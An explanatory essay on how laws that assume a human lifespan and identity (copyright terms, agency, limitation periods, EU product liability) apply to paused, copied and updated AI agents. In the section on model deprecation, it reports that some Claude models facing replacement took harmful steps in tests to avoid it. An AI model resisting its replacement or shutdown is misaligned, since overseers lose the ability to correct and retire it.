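# Legal rules that assume a human life, body and identity, and how AI agents strain them

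## The human facts that legal rules rely on, and what an AI agent is

Many legal rules depend on facts about human beings so ordinary that statutes rarely mention them. Everyone has a date of birth and will have a date of death. Everyone has one body, which is in one place at a time, and the person who signs a contract on Monday is the person who owes the money on Friday. Copyright terms, time limits for lawsuits, trusts, inheritance, residence and debt all rely on one or more of these facts. Some of the facts don't hold for companies, which can outlive all their founders, and lawyers long ago wrote special rules to deal with this. Even fewer of them hold for AI agents. An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world with little human review.

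Suppose an antique map dealer in Chicago sets up an agent in May 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. The agent answers buyers, bids in online auctions and writes the catalogue. In July the dealer copies the agent, including its memory, and has the copy handle the European side of the business. In September she pauses the original, then restarts it four years later. By then the copy has made several hundred purchases that the original has no record of, and Anthropic has withdrawn the model both started on.

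These events would raise several legal questions for the dealer. Just before the pause, a buyer emailed the original agent to say that a map was a forgery. Do the four years of the pause count towards the dealer's deadline for suing whoever sold it to her? If the copy agreed to an absurd price in Antwerp, who owes the money? If the dealer had died in the second year while the copy was still bidding, for whom would it have been bidding? Which country may tax the trade? Does copyright exist in the catalogue, and if so, how long does it last, given that the usual term runs from the author's death?

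### Persons that law recognises and persons that law creates

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Most legal systems have two kinds, as Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?*. A natural person is a human being, who qualifies simply by being human. The other kind is a body created by law, usually a company but sometimes a religious body, public authority or international organisation.

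Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish between persons the law recognises and persons it constitutes. A child exists before the state registers the birth, whereas a company exists because somebody filed papers under a statute that gives such filings that effect. Because the law creates companies, a court can also dissolve one, or hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. International law leaves a state very little room to withdraw legal recognition from a human being. Alexander and colleagues argue that even the rivers to which some countries have granted personhood fit this distinction, because the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains a thing.

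Civil registries record the identity of human beings. A United Nations expert group, working with the World Bank, developed the UN's operational definition of legal identity as the basic characteristics of an individual's identity, such as "name, sex, place and date of birth". A civil registry confers legal identity by registering the birth and issuing a certificate. If nobody registered the birth, a legally recognised identification authority can confer it instead. When the person dies, "legal identity is retired by the issuance of a death certificate". Human lives are not interrupted or duplicated, so the definition makes no provision for either.

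Such a certificate would be awkward to fill in for the map dealer's agent. The model's technical name includes the date 29 September 2025, the dealer wrote the agent's instructions in May 2026, and the copy started work in July. Any of these could count as the date of birth, but none comes with a place, and no single event would obviously be the agent's death.

A person can also hold a right without being able to exercise it. Capacity is the legal ability to take a binding step oneself, such as making a contract or serving as a trustee, someone who holds property for the benefit of others. A newborn can inherit a house but cannot sell it, so a guardian or a court has to act. A company is a legal person, but directors and employees have to sign for it. The map dealer's agent is in the opposite position to the newborn, because it negotiates and pays but holds no rights. Its deals can still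 bind the dealer, because the law treats them as the dealer's own. Chesterman cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model statute that gives effect to contracts concluded by software without treating the software as a person. On this approach, an algorithm's mistake binds its user much as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

### Weights, instances, copies and forks

The word "agent" had a legal meaning long before it had a technical one. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Both the agent and the principal must therefore be persons. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on this body of law to analyse software that takes an open-ended goal, makes a plan, and uses tools such as search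 engines and spreadsheets to carry it out. A plain language model, by contrast, produces text on request. The map dealer is a principal in the ordinary sense, because the software acts on her behalf, even though it could not be an agent under the Restatement.

Such a system is built around a trained model. Training produces an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights. To run the model, a computer turns the text so far into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a prediction of the next token, a fragment of text. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same throughout. They are stored data, and whoever holds them can copy them like any other file.

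An instance is one running use of a model, with its own instructions and memory. The map dealer's agent and a hospital's scheduling assistant could run on identical weights and share nothing else. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the guide to a service for running agents, distinguishes the agent (a model with its instructions and tools) from the session, which is "a running agent instance" working on a specific task. A customer can define an agent once and start many sessions from it.

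An instance has a memory because the system feeds the record of earlier steps back into the model. While the instance runs, the computer also keeps intermediate results for every earlier token, which hold far more information than the text does. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate in *Where is the Mind?* that in Llama 3 70B, a model at least twenty times smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from the previous hundred tokens. A computer with the same text and weights can rebuild those results, but different weights will produce different results even from the same text.

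Longer-term memory is even easier to move. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that a customer can export, share among several agents and roll back to an earlier version. An audit log records the agent and session each memory came from. So one agent can act on information that only another agent received, and a customer can restore an agent's memory to its state before an unwelcome email arrived.

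Pausing an agent means stopping it while keeping the files needed to restart it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why this is now routine. The company first ran everything in one container, a sealed software environment, and if the container failed, the session was lost. Its engineers then split the system into a log of all events, a control loop that calls the model, and a workspace where the model runs code and edits files. If the loop crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last entry. If the workspace fails, the system can build another from a standard recipe. With this design, a three-year pause differs from a three-second one mainly in how long the log goes unread. Anthropic's *Session operations* lists "idle", meaning waiting for input, as one of a session's ordinary states. A customer can also archive a session or delete it, and deletion comes closest to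 an ending.

A copy is a second instance made from the same weights, with or without the first one's memory. Forking an agent means making copies that then diverge in memory, instructions or goals. Anthropic offers developers a setting that forks a session. The new session gets its own identifier and a copy of the original's history, which it then adds to without changing the original. The setting copies only the history, so if a forked agent edits a file, the change is visible to any other session working in the same directory. The map dealer's two agents would thus have separate histories from July onwards but, unless she arranged things differently, would share one stock list and one bank account.

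None of these operations ties an instance to a particular machine. Large models often need several processors at once to answer a single message. Providers also run many identical servers and send each new message to whichever is convenient. In an example Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers, one step of a conversation may run in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. Clusters of processors also often interweave the computations for many different chats, as Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*. The same model can even run on different makes of chip. Anthropic's service uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ (2025) reported on a run of faults in which each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so customers' experiences of the same model depended on where their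 requests were sent.

For this reason, philosophers who ask which thing a user is talking to have mostly rejected the hardware as an answer. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for virtual entities tied to threads of conversation and memory. Beckmann and Butlin lean towards the instance of one model in one conversation. If a provider swaps the model halfway through a conversation, the same interlocutor carries on in Chalmers's view, but a new one takes over the transcript in the instance view. The same question would arise when the map dealer's agent returned in 2030, and a court that had to count agents would find it no easier to answer.

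### Retirement and return

Developers often withdraw models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, after two months' notice, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement. Requests to a retired model fail, so to a customer whose software depended on it, retirement looks like the end of the model.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), however, Anthropic promised on 4 November 2025 to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company, so that it could make past models available again. Its reasons included that users grow attached to particular models, that researchers want to compare old models with new ones, and that some Claude models facing replacement had taken harmful steps in tests to avoid it. Its most speculative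 reason was that models might have morally relevant preferences. Storing weights costs little, but keeping models publicly available is expensive, and Anthropic says the cost is roughly proportional to the number of models it serves.

A model can remain in use after it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through the full process under the new commitments. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of the company's chat service could still use it, and developers could request access. Anthropic did not promise the same for every model, though it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Retirement dates can also differ by platform. Amazon and Google set their own schedules on their cloud services, so the same weights may be retired on one platform and still in use on another.

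Governments can also cause an interruption. In mid-2026, federal restrictions kept users from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The dispute lasted weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, and Anthropic was to start restoring access on 1 July, according to Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

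The preservation promise has limits that matter for a legal argument. It is one company's voluntary undertaking and lasts only as long as the company does. It covers the weights but not the logs, which hold the history of any particular agent and which the customer may delete. Restoring the map dealer's agent as it stood in September 2026 would require both. She would otherwise have either a Sonnet 4.5 with no information about her shop or a newer model working from the old agent's records.

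### Things in law, and two separate questions

Courts and legislatures that have ruled on the matter treat AI systems as things. Alexander and colleagues reached that conclusion in 2025 after reviewing tort law (the law of compensation for harm), copyright and AI safety statutes. Utah and other states have passed laws denying AI systems personhood. When a thing does damage, courts look for a person responsible, such as the owner of a dog that bites. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida over a car with automated driving, that meant the driver or the company. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could give AI systems some form of personhood, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

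Each rule therefore raises the questions of how it works today, when an agent is something that a person owns or uses, and how it would work if agents could hold rights or duties themselves. The answers can differ widely, as the email about the forged map shows. Today the claim against the seller belongs to the dealer, and the dispute is about what she knew, what she should have found out, and whether a message in her agent's files counts as notice to her. If the agent held the claim, a court would have to decide whether a message in its stored files counts as its knowledge, and whether the system that restarts in 2030 on a different model is the same claimant.

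The second question has two versions, because the law could either create a company-like person around an agent or recognise the agent as it recognises a human being. Alexander and colleagues argue that these two kinds of person are mutually exclusive and that a created person cannot later become a recognised one. A legislature that created a person could set a starting date, an address and a way of winding it up. A legislature that recognised the agent would have to find those facts in the agent itself, whose weights many instances share and whose log anyone with access can copy.

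## Copyright measured by a life: Thaler v. Perlmutter

Copyright gives the author of an original text, picture or other work the exclusive right to copy and sell it for a limited time. In the United States, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a rule that works only if the author will die. A federal appeals court relied partly on that rule in 2025 when it held that a machine cannot be an author, rejecting a claim brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler.

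### Thaler's application

Thaler built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In May 2019 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register the picture. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote on the form that the machine had created the work autonomously. The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler twice asked for reconsideration. Both times he agreed that the picture had no traditional human author, but he argued that it should have copyright anyway.

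That concession later lost him an argument. When he sued, he also claimed to be the author himself because he had instructed the machine, but the district court held that he had given up this argument by not raising it with the Office. It upheld the refusal in 2023. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed on 18 March 2025, in an opinion by Judge Millett that Justia's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) reproduces in full. Shira Perlmutter was the head of the Copyright Office. The appeals court held that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires every work to have a human author in the first instance. It did not decide whether the Constitution requires the same.

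Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2025. The government waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response anyway, then denied the petition on 2 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The justices gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit's decision therefore stands, but the justices have not endorsed it. They could still take up human authorship in a later case (law firm Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

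### Seven provisions about authors

The Copyright Act contains no definition of "author". Judge Millett therefore looked at the provisions that concern authors, and at those that concern machines, and made seven points:

1. Under section 201(a), copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists. A machine cannot own property.
2. Under section 302(a), copyright lasts for the author's life and 70 years more. Machines do not have lives, and people do not generally measure how long a machine works by the length of a human life.
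3. Under section 203(a)(2), a dead author's widow, widower, children or grandchildren inherit the right to cancel certain transfers of the copyright. Machines have no spouses or heirs.
4. Under section 204(a), a transfer of copyright needs a signed document. A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one.
5. Section 104(a) protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, which is roughly the place that the law treats as a person's permanent home. Machines have neither.
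6. Under section 101, a joint work is one whose authors intended to merge their contributions into a single whole. Machines, in the court's view, have no minds and intend nothing.
7. Wherever machines appear in the Act, they appear as tools. Section 101 defines a computer program as instructions for bringing about a result, and section 117 concerns a machine's owner, who may have it maintained or repaired.

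Replacing "author" with "machine" throughout the Act would produce provisions on a machine's widow and nationality. "Machine" would also mean both the creator of a work and the equipment the creator uses.

The court did not hold that an author must meet all of these descriptions. Many authors have no children, and some have no domicile. Authors have not always needed to be able to own property either. Under the nineteenth-century doctrine of coverture, married women could not own copyrights, but their books were eligible for copyright. The opinion cites an 1892 Supreme Court case in which the justices recognised a Mrs Terhune as the author of a book although, as a married woman, she could not own property.

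The court used the seven facts as evidence of what Congress meant by "author", so together they could support a necessary condition even though none of them is necessary. Similarly, a school whose rules mention pupils' parents, packed lunches and handwriting has plainly written them for children, although an orphan who types can still enrol. Mrs Terhune lacked only one of the attributes, because another body of law had taken it from her, while the Creativity Machine had none of them.

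Still, listing seven points makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Three of them (property, signature, and domicile or nationality) depend on the fact that a machine is not a legal person. A company is not human either, but it owns property, has a home state and signs through its officers. Section 204(a), printed in full in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, also accepts the signature of the owner's "duly authorized agent", words the court left out when it quoted the provision. Section 104(a) makes nationality and domicile irrelevant for unpublished works, so an author of such works needs neither. Intention matters only when two or more authors work together. The widow's right to cancel transfers does not exist for works made for hire, which include what employees write in their jobs. The treatment of machines as tools is better evidence, because it concerns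 machines directly and does not depend on their lacking a legal status that a legislature could give them.

The court also relied on history. The Copyright Office adopted its human authorship rule in 1973. The next year Congress set up a commission on new technology and copyright, whose final report in 1978 compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument". The judges inferred from this that "author" already had a settled meaning when Congress passed the Act in 1976. The commission's comparison does not suit the map dealer's agent, which works out for itself how to describe a map. But the court had to decide what Congress meant in 1976. Later changes in computers are a reason to amend the Act, which only Congress can do. Judge Millett made the same point with Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and left the question of such creative machines to Congress and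 the Copyright Office.

### A copyright term without a lifespan

American law began measuring copyright by the author's life in 1978. From the first statute in 1790 until then, the term was a fixed number of years, most recently 28 years from publication with one renewal, for a total of 56. The House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Duration of copyright*, gives the reasons for the change. People were living longer, and more and more authors were losing protection for their early books while they were still writing. Most other countries already based the term on the author's life. The committee also thought such a term would be simpler, because "the death of the author is a definite, determinable event" and all of an author's works, including every revision, would become free to copy on the same date.

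An AI agent has no definite date of death. Anthropic retired the map dealer's model in November 2026 but has promised to keep the weights, and the dealer may keep her agent's log. If the copyright in the catalogue ran from the agent's death, a publisher who wanted to reprint it would have to decide whether the agent died when the model was retired, when somebody deleted the log, or not at all. If the original agent and its copy had written the catalogue together, the term would run from the end of whichever lasted longer, because section 302(b) measures the term of a joint work from the death of its last surviving author.

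The Act provides for authors whose death nobody can trace. Once 95 years have passed since publication or 120 since creation, whichever comes first, anyone may ask the Copyright Office to certify that its records contain no sign that the author is alive or died less than 70 years ago. With that certificate, a publisher may presume that the author has been dead for at least 70 years. But under section 302(d), anyone with an interest in the copyright may record a statement that the author is still living. An agent's owner could file one every few decades for as long as the agent's files survived, and the copyright might never end, although the Constitution allows Congress to grant copyright only "for limited Times".

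Section 302(c) already avoids these difficulties by giving anonymous works, pseudonymous works and works made for hire a fixed term of 95 years from first publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines a work made for hire as either something an employee prepares as part of the job or a commissioned work of one of nine kinds, including translations, compilations and atlases, if both sides agree in a signed document that it is one. The employer or customer "is considered the author". A company has no date of death, so Congress had to give it a term in years. The House committee chose 75 and 100 years because they came close, on average, to the life-plus-50 term it was proposing for everyone else. In 1998 Congress added 20 years to all three figures.

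The judges were therefore right that the fixed term approximates a human life, but it is the average life, and nobody has to find out when a particular author died. Suppose the map dealer's catalogue was written and published in 2026. The expiry date depends on when the writer dies if a freelance writer wrote it and kept the copyright, but not if an employee of the dealer's company wrote it. Under section 305, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*, every term runs to the end of the calendar year.

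| Who wrote the catalogue in 2026 | How the term runs | Last day of US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer who dies in 2030 | 2030 + 70 | 31 December 2100 |
| Freelancer who dies in 2070 | 2070 + 70 | 31 December 2140 |
| Employee, catalogue published in 2026 | 2026 + 95 | 31 December 2121 |
| Employee, catalogue never published | 2026 + 120 | 31 December 2146 |

The freelancer's copyright in a published catalogue would expire in the same year as the company's if the freelancer died in 2051, 25 years after publication. If the freelancer lived longer, their copyright would outlast the company's.

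A fixed term has a drawback for agents too, because section 101 treats each version of a work as a separate work with its own date of creation. The House committee had hoped that the life-based term would end disputes over which parts of later editions were old and which were new. An agent that rewrites a catalogue every night would produce hundreds of versions a year, and a rival would have to date the passage it wanted to copy. But a log that records the time of every change could make the dating fairly easy.

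### Why the fixed term did not help Thaler

Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, which would make the picture a work made for hire and Thaler its legal author. The copyright would then not depend on an author's lifespan or widow. He pointed out that companies, which are not human, can already be authors in this way.

He lost the argument at each stage. The Copyright Office's review board found that he had no contract with the machine. The district court held that an employer can only take over a copyright that exists, and that this picture never had one. The appeals court relied on section 102(a), under which copyright protects "original works of authorship". That requirement also applies to works made for hire, and the judges had just concluded that authorship means human authorship. They added that an employer is only "considered" the author. When an employee writes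 a catalogue, there is a human author, and the law passes the copyright to the employer at once. The fixed term replaces the human author's lifespan, but a human must still have made the work.

The court put considerable weight on the word "considered". The phrase could also be read as making the employer an author for every purpose of the Act, with no human author behind it. The House report supports the court's reading, since it refers to cases where "the 'author' is not an individual" and puts "author" in quotation marks. Thaler would have gained little from the other reading, because he still needed a work of authorship under section 102(a). His employment argument, like his main one, therefore depended on the meaning of "author".

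The map dealer therefore cannot register the catalogue with her agent as the author. She might be able to register it as her own work if she contributed enough, but she would have to disclose what the agent wrote. The court stressed that people can hold copyright in works they make with the help of AI, and the Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material. The Office looks at how much of the work comes from the human applicant. In 2023 it refused to register the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, although a person had applied as the author. The dealer would have copyright in her own essays, and perhaps in her selection and arrangement of the entries. Rivals could probably copy the descriptions that the agent wrote by itself.

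If a legislature made the agent a legal person, the objections about property and signatures would disappear, and the agent could buy the copyright in a freelancer's catalogue. That copyright would still expire 70 years after the freelancer's death, whatever happened to the agent. But the agent could not become the author of its own descriptions, because the court required a human author and a legal person need not be human. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and American law treats them as authors only of works that humans made for them. For the agent to be an author, Congress would also have to change the Copyright Act. The change to the term could be as short as adding AI-generated works to the list in section 302(c).

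### The British rule for computer-generated works

The British Parliament made a different choice in the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work without a human author, section 9(3) treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author. Under section 12, copyright in a human author's work expires 70 years after the end of the year in which the author dies, and copyright in a computer-generated work expires 50 years after the end of the year in which it was made.

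This drafting avoids most of the seven difficulties in *Thaler*. The author is someone who can own property and sign documents, and the term does not depend on anyone's death, so a company can also be the author. If the map dealer ran her shop from London, she would probably be the author of her agent's catalogue, and the copyright would end on 31 December 2076. Neither her pausing the agent nor Anthropic's retiring the model would change this.

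The rule also seems to conflict with copyright's originality requirement. Copyright covers literary and artistic works only if they are original, and British courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, one that expresses creative choices and a personal touch. A work with no human author seems unlikely to pass that test. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges the contradiction. It says a court is unlikely to conclude that section 9(3) can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but no case has settled how a judge would apply it. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, and courts there have hardly tested them either.

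The government also doubts that the rule is still useful. Lord Young, the minister who introduced it in 1987, wanted people to invest in artificial intelligence with confidence, and the examples then in mind, such as weather maps and statistical data, were expensive to produce. A general-purpose model now produces text and pictures very cheaply, so there is less reason to grant a monopoly as a reward. The United States and China have no such rule and attract more AI investment than Britain. In the government's consultation, 78% of those who answered the online questions on the subject opposed keeping the protection as it was. Most responses to the consultation came from creative workers and their organisations, so the figure is a poor guide to general opinion. But AI companies did little to defend the rule, and OpenAI said that removing it would not affect the company. Some respondents suggested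 keeping the protection but cutting it to between two and ten years.

In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection unless evidence of its value emerged, and to keep monitoring its use in the meantime. Sections 9(3) and 12(7) are still in force. Committee chair Caroline Dinenage complained in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October to the minister for creative industries, that the government had still not set out what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright, and that it was unclear which minister was in charge.

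Some AI output would still have copyright in Britain after the removal. Sound recordings, films and broadcasts have a separate protection that rewards the producer's investment and does not depend on human creativity, so a recording of birdsong qualifies just as a recording of a string quartet does. If the dealer's agent produced an audio guide to her maps, she could still stop others from copying the recording. To protect the written catalogue, she would have to show which parts were her own creative work, much as she would in Chicago.

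## Time limits on claims when an agent is paused or updated

A claim for compensation expires if the claimant does not go to court within a set time, called the limitation period. The law often counts this period from the day the claimant knew, or should have known, of the harm. Some laws add a long-stop, a final deadline counted from a fixed event such as a sale, regardless of what the claimant knew. Both limits suit people and products that continue without a break, but an agent can be paused for twelve years and then restarted within minutes, possibly as a different version.

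Under today's law, a pause seldom affects the time limit, because the claim belongs to a person who could have sued during the pause. Suppose the map dealer's agent bought the forged map and the seller delivered it in June 2026. Almost every American state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, which give a buyer four years from delivery to sue over a broken warranty, whether or not the buyer knew of the defect. The dealer's time runs out in June 2030, three months before she restarts the agent and finds the email about the forgery. Courts have applied this rule to art as well as machinery. In *Wilson v. Hammer Holdings* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected the claim of a couple who had bought a painting as a Vuillard in 1961 and learned only in the 1980s that it was a fake.

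If the seller lied, the dealer could also sue for fraud. Illinois allows five years for that, counted from when she knew or should have known of the fraud. She has until September 2031 if the email of September 2026 gave her notice, or until 2035 if the count starts when she reads it in 2030. A court would probably choose the earlier date, because she gave that address to her buyers, and a careful dealer who switched off the software that answered their emails would have read the emails herself or redirected them.

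### Why claims expire

Time limits on claims exist partly because evidence disappears as witnesses forget and businesses throw away old papers. Defendants also want to close their books eventually and buy insurance at a calculable price, and claimants who know about a harm ought to act on it. *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future* (Tulibacka, 2025) describes every time limit as a compromise between claimants and defendants, and between society's interests in seeing justice done and in getting new products.

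A complete log weakens the argument that time limits are needed because evidence gets lost. If the developer has also kept the model weights, an expert could run the same inputs through the same model even after twelve years. But the log covers only what reached the agent. By 2041 the buyer who wrote the email may be dead and the seller's records gone, and experts would have to reconstruct what counted as careful design in 2027. One side of the dispute also holds the log and can delete it. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but claims against them may be possible for ten years. Complete logs are therefore a good argument for longer limits only if the law also makes people keep them.

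Logs do not shorten the time a defendant is exposed to claims. A developer that sold an agent in 2027 needs insurance or reserves for every year in which somebody could sue. Counting only running time, as some car guarantees count miles, could cause practical problems, because insurers write their policies by the calendar year and a developer may not know whether a customer has paused an agent or abandoned it. The argument for doing so is that a stored agent hurts nobody and its files do not deteriorate. But software still ages in storage, as the services it connects to change, attackers find its security holes and its instructions become outdated.

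A duty to act promptly makes sense only for someone who can act. Today that is the agent's owner, who can still call a lawyer while the agent is paused. The duty would not make sense for a paused agent that held the claim itself if nobody else could bring it.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, contains some of the most detailed rules anywhere on liability for software that changes after its sale. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that a business places on the EU market, or first puts into service there, after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product that reached the market on that day, because the old directive covers only earlier products. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU)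 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Liability under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not depend on fault. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Software counts as a product. According to the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of the directive, this includes AI systems, whether a customer installs them or uses them through the cloud. The developer counts as the manufacturer.

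Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, harm to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The map dealer could not recover the absurd price that her agent's copy agreed to in Antwerp, because that loss is purely financial. A family whose household agent overheated the boiler could claim for burns and a ruined carpet.

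The directive sets three periods:

- Under Article 16, the injured person has three years to sue, counted from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a business they could hold liable.
- Under Article 17, the right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market or went into service, unless the injured person has sued by then. The directive calls this long-stop the expiry period.
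- If the injured person could not sue within ten years because a personal injury was slow to show itself, the ten years become 25.

The recitals justify the expiry period on the grounds that products age and safety standards rise, so liability with no time limit would be unreasonable. That reasoning also applies to a stored agent, although a stored agent does not wear out as a ladder does.

National law decides what suspends the three-year period. Article 17 does not provide for suspending the ten-year period, and Article 3 forbids member states to keep rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless the directive allows it. A national parliament therefore could not pause the ten-year period while an agent is off.

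The Court of Justice of the European Union recently upheld the ten-year limit in the old directive. The claimant received a vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur in March 2003, reported symptoms from 2004, and was diagnosed with a progressive muscle disease in 2008. A French compensation board dismissed her application in 2016 because its experts could not establish that the vaccine had caused the illness (Dilworth 2026, *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*). She sued in June 2020, more than seventeen years after the injection. A French appeal court asked whether the ten-year limit denied people with progressive diseases their right of access to a court. Advocate General Medina, who advised the judges, thought that in some cases it did, and also wanted the three-year period to start only when the disease had stopped developing. Tulibacka objected that some diseases stabilise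 only at death, which would leave companies waiting for lawsuits from the patients' families.

The judges upheld the ten-year long-stop on 26 March 2026. According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), they reasoned that a patient can sue as soon as the damage has definitively become apparent, that suing interrupts the ten years, and that a progressive illness is likely to appear within that time. They also held that a victim may sue the manufacturer for fault under national law, alongside a claim under the directive. National law may allow more time for a fault claim, so this route matters to anyone whose ten years have run out.

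### When an update starts a new ten years

If somebody substantially modifies a product, Article 17 starts a new ten-year period when the modified product reaches the market or goes into service, because it is essentially a new product. For software, the recitals start the period when the modification is actually made, and they apply the same rule to an AI system that changes substantially through continuous learning. Ordinary updates do not restart the period.

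Under Article 4, a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold that product safety law sets for the product. If product safety law sets no threshold, the modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

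A security patch for the household agent would meet neither condition. Replacing the model with a newer one that does the same job better might change the agent's performance, but a sensible developer would have foreseen the replacement in its risk assessment. Giving an agent that used to order groceries control over the gas supply would almost certainly meet both conditions. Learning is harder to judge because it happens in small steps. An agent that gradually comes to ignore a temperature limit may become dangerous with no clear date of change, and a court would have to choose a date from the log.

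The condition about foresight gives developers a reason to write broad risk assessments, because the more changes they foresee, the fewer can restart the ten years. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that go on learning: changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, do not count as substantial modifications. But a broad assessment does not let a developer escape liability within the first ten years. The recitals of the Product Liability Directive state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The developer also cannot argue that a defect appeared only after the sale if the defect came from software, or from a lack of safety updates, within the developer's control. A developer keeps that control as long as it can send updates.

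### An agent restarted after twelve years

Suppose a developer places the household agent on the EU market on 1 March 2027. A family uses it in a holiday house, pauses it in January 2029 and restarts it on 1 May 2041. The developer has kept the model available. On 1 June 2041 the agent overheats the boiler and burns a guest.

If nobody has substantially modified the agent, the guest's right to compensation from the developer expired when the ten-year period ended on 1 March 2037. That was more than four years before the burn, although the agent had run for less than two years. The 25-year period, which would last until 1 March 2052, does not apply because it covers injuries that are slow to appear, and a burn appears at once. The directive also makes no exception for hidden defects, although this one lay hidden for fourteen years.

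But if the developer substantially modified the agent on the day of the restart, by giving it control over the gas supply, a new period runs until 1 May 2051. The three-year limit also applies, so if the guest learned by 1 September 2041 that the agent was defective and who had made it, they must sue by 1 September 2044. For a lung disease that emerged slowly after a gas leak in the same week, the final deadline would be 1 May 2066.

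| Modification of the agent | Ten years start | Ten years end | Claim for the burn of 1 June 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only ordinary updates | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2037 | Too late |
| Substantial update before the pause, on 1 November 2028 | 1 November 2028 | 1 November 2038 | Too late |
| Substantial update at the restart, on 1 May 2041 | 1 May 2041 | 1 May 2051 | Possible, within the three years |
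| Substantial change through learning, on 1 September 2041 | 1 September 2041 | 1 September 2051 | Too late, though a later injury could qualify |

The guest's claim is weakest when the agent has gone fourteen years without an update, even though that agent is probably the least safe of the four. A developer can be liable for failing to provide safety updates, but only until the ten-year period ends.

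Liability also depends on who modified the agent. If the developer made or authorised the modification, the developer is liable. If a technician made it without the developer's consent and then put the agent into service commercially, the directive treats the technician as the manufacturer. The technician can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. The guest would then claim against the original developer, which would argue that its own ten-year period ended in 2037. Article 17 does not specify whether a modification made without the original manufacturer's consent starts a new liability period for that manufacturer. The better reading is probably that it does not, since otherwise a technician could revive a developer's liability without the developer's knowledge.

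An argument that the long-stop violates the guest's right of access to a court would probably fail. The European Court of Human Rights did accept such an argument in *Howald Moor v. Switzerland* (2014), where a mechanic had worked with asbestos until 1978 and doctors found his cancer in 2004, long after the Swiss ten-year period had ended. The EU judges held that this precedent could not help LF, because damage like hers was likely to appear in time. The guest is closer to the mechanic, since nobody can sue in 2037 over a burn that happens in 2041. But the mechanic was exposed to asbestos before the period ended, whereas the agent did nothing to the guest until afterwards. The long-stop also bars claims by anyone who falls from a twelve-year-old ladder, and the guest can still sue the family for carelessness, or the developer for fault if national law allows it.

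Copying also makes it unclear when the ten years start. They run from the first supply of "a product", and each ladder is a separate product. If the family copied the agent's files in 2041 and ran the copy, it might count as the 2027 product or as a new one that nobody has yet placed on the market. The directive has no rule on this. A developer would prefer to count from the release of each version, and a customer from the day of their own purchase. Counting from the customer's purchase is closer to the treatment of ladders, and it would stop a developer from selling the same old version in 2036 with only a year of liability left.

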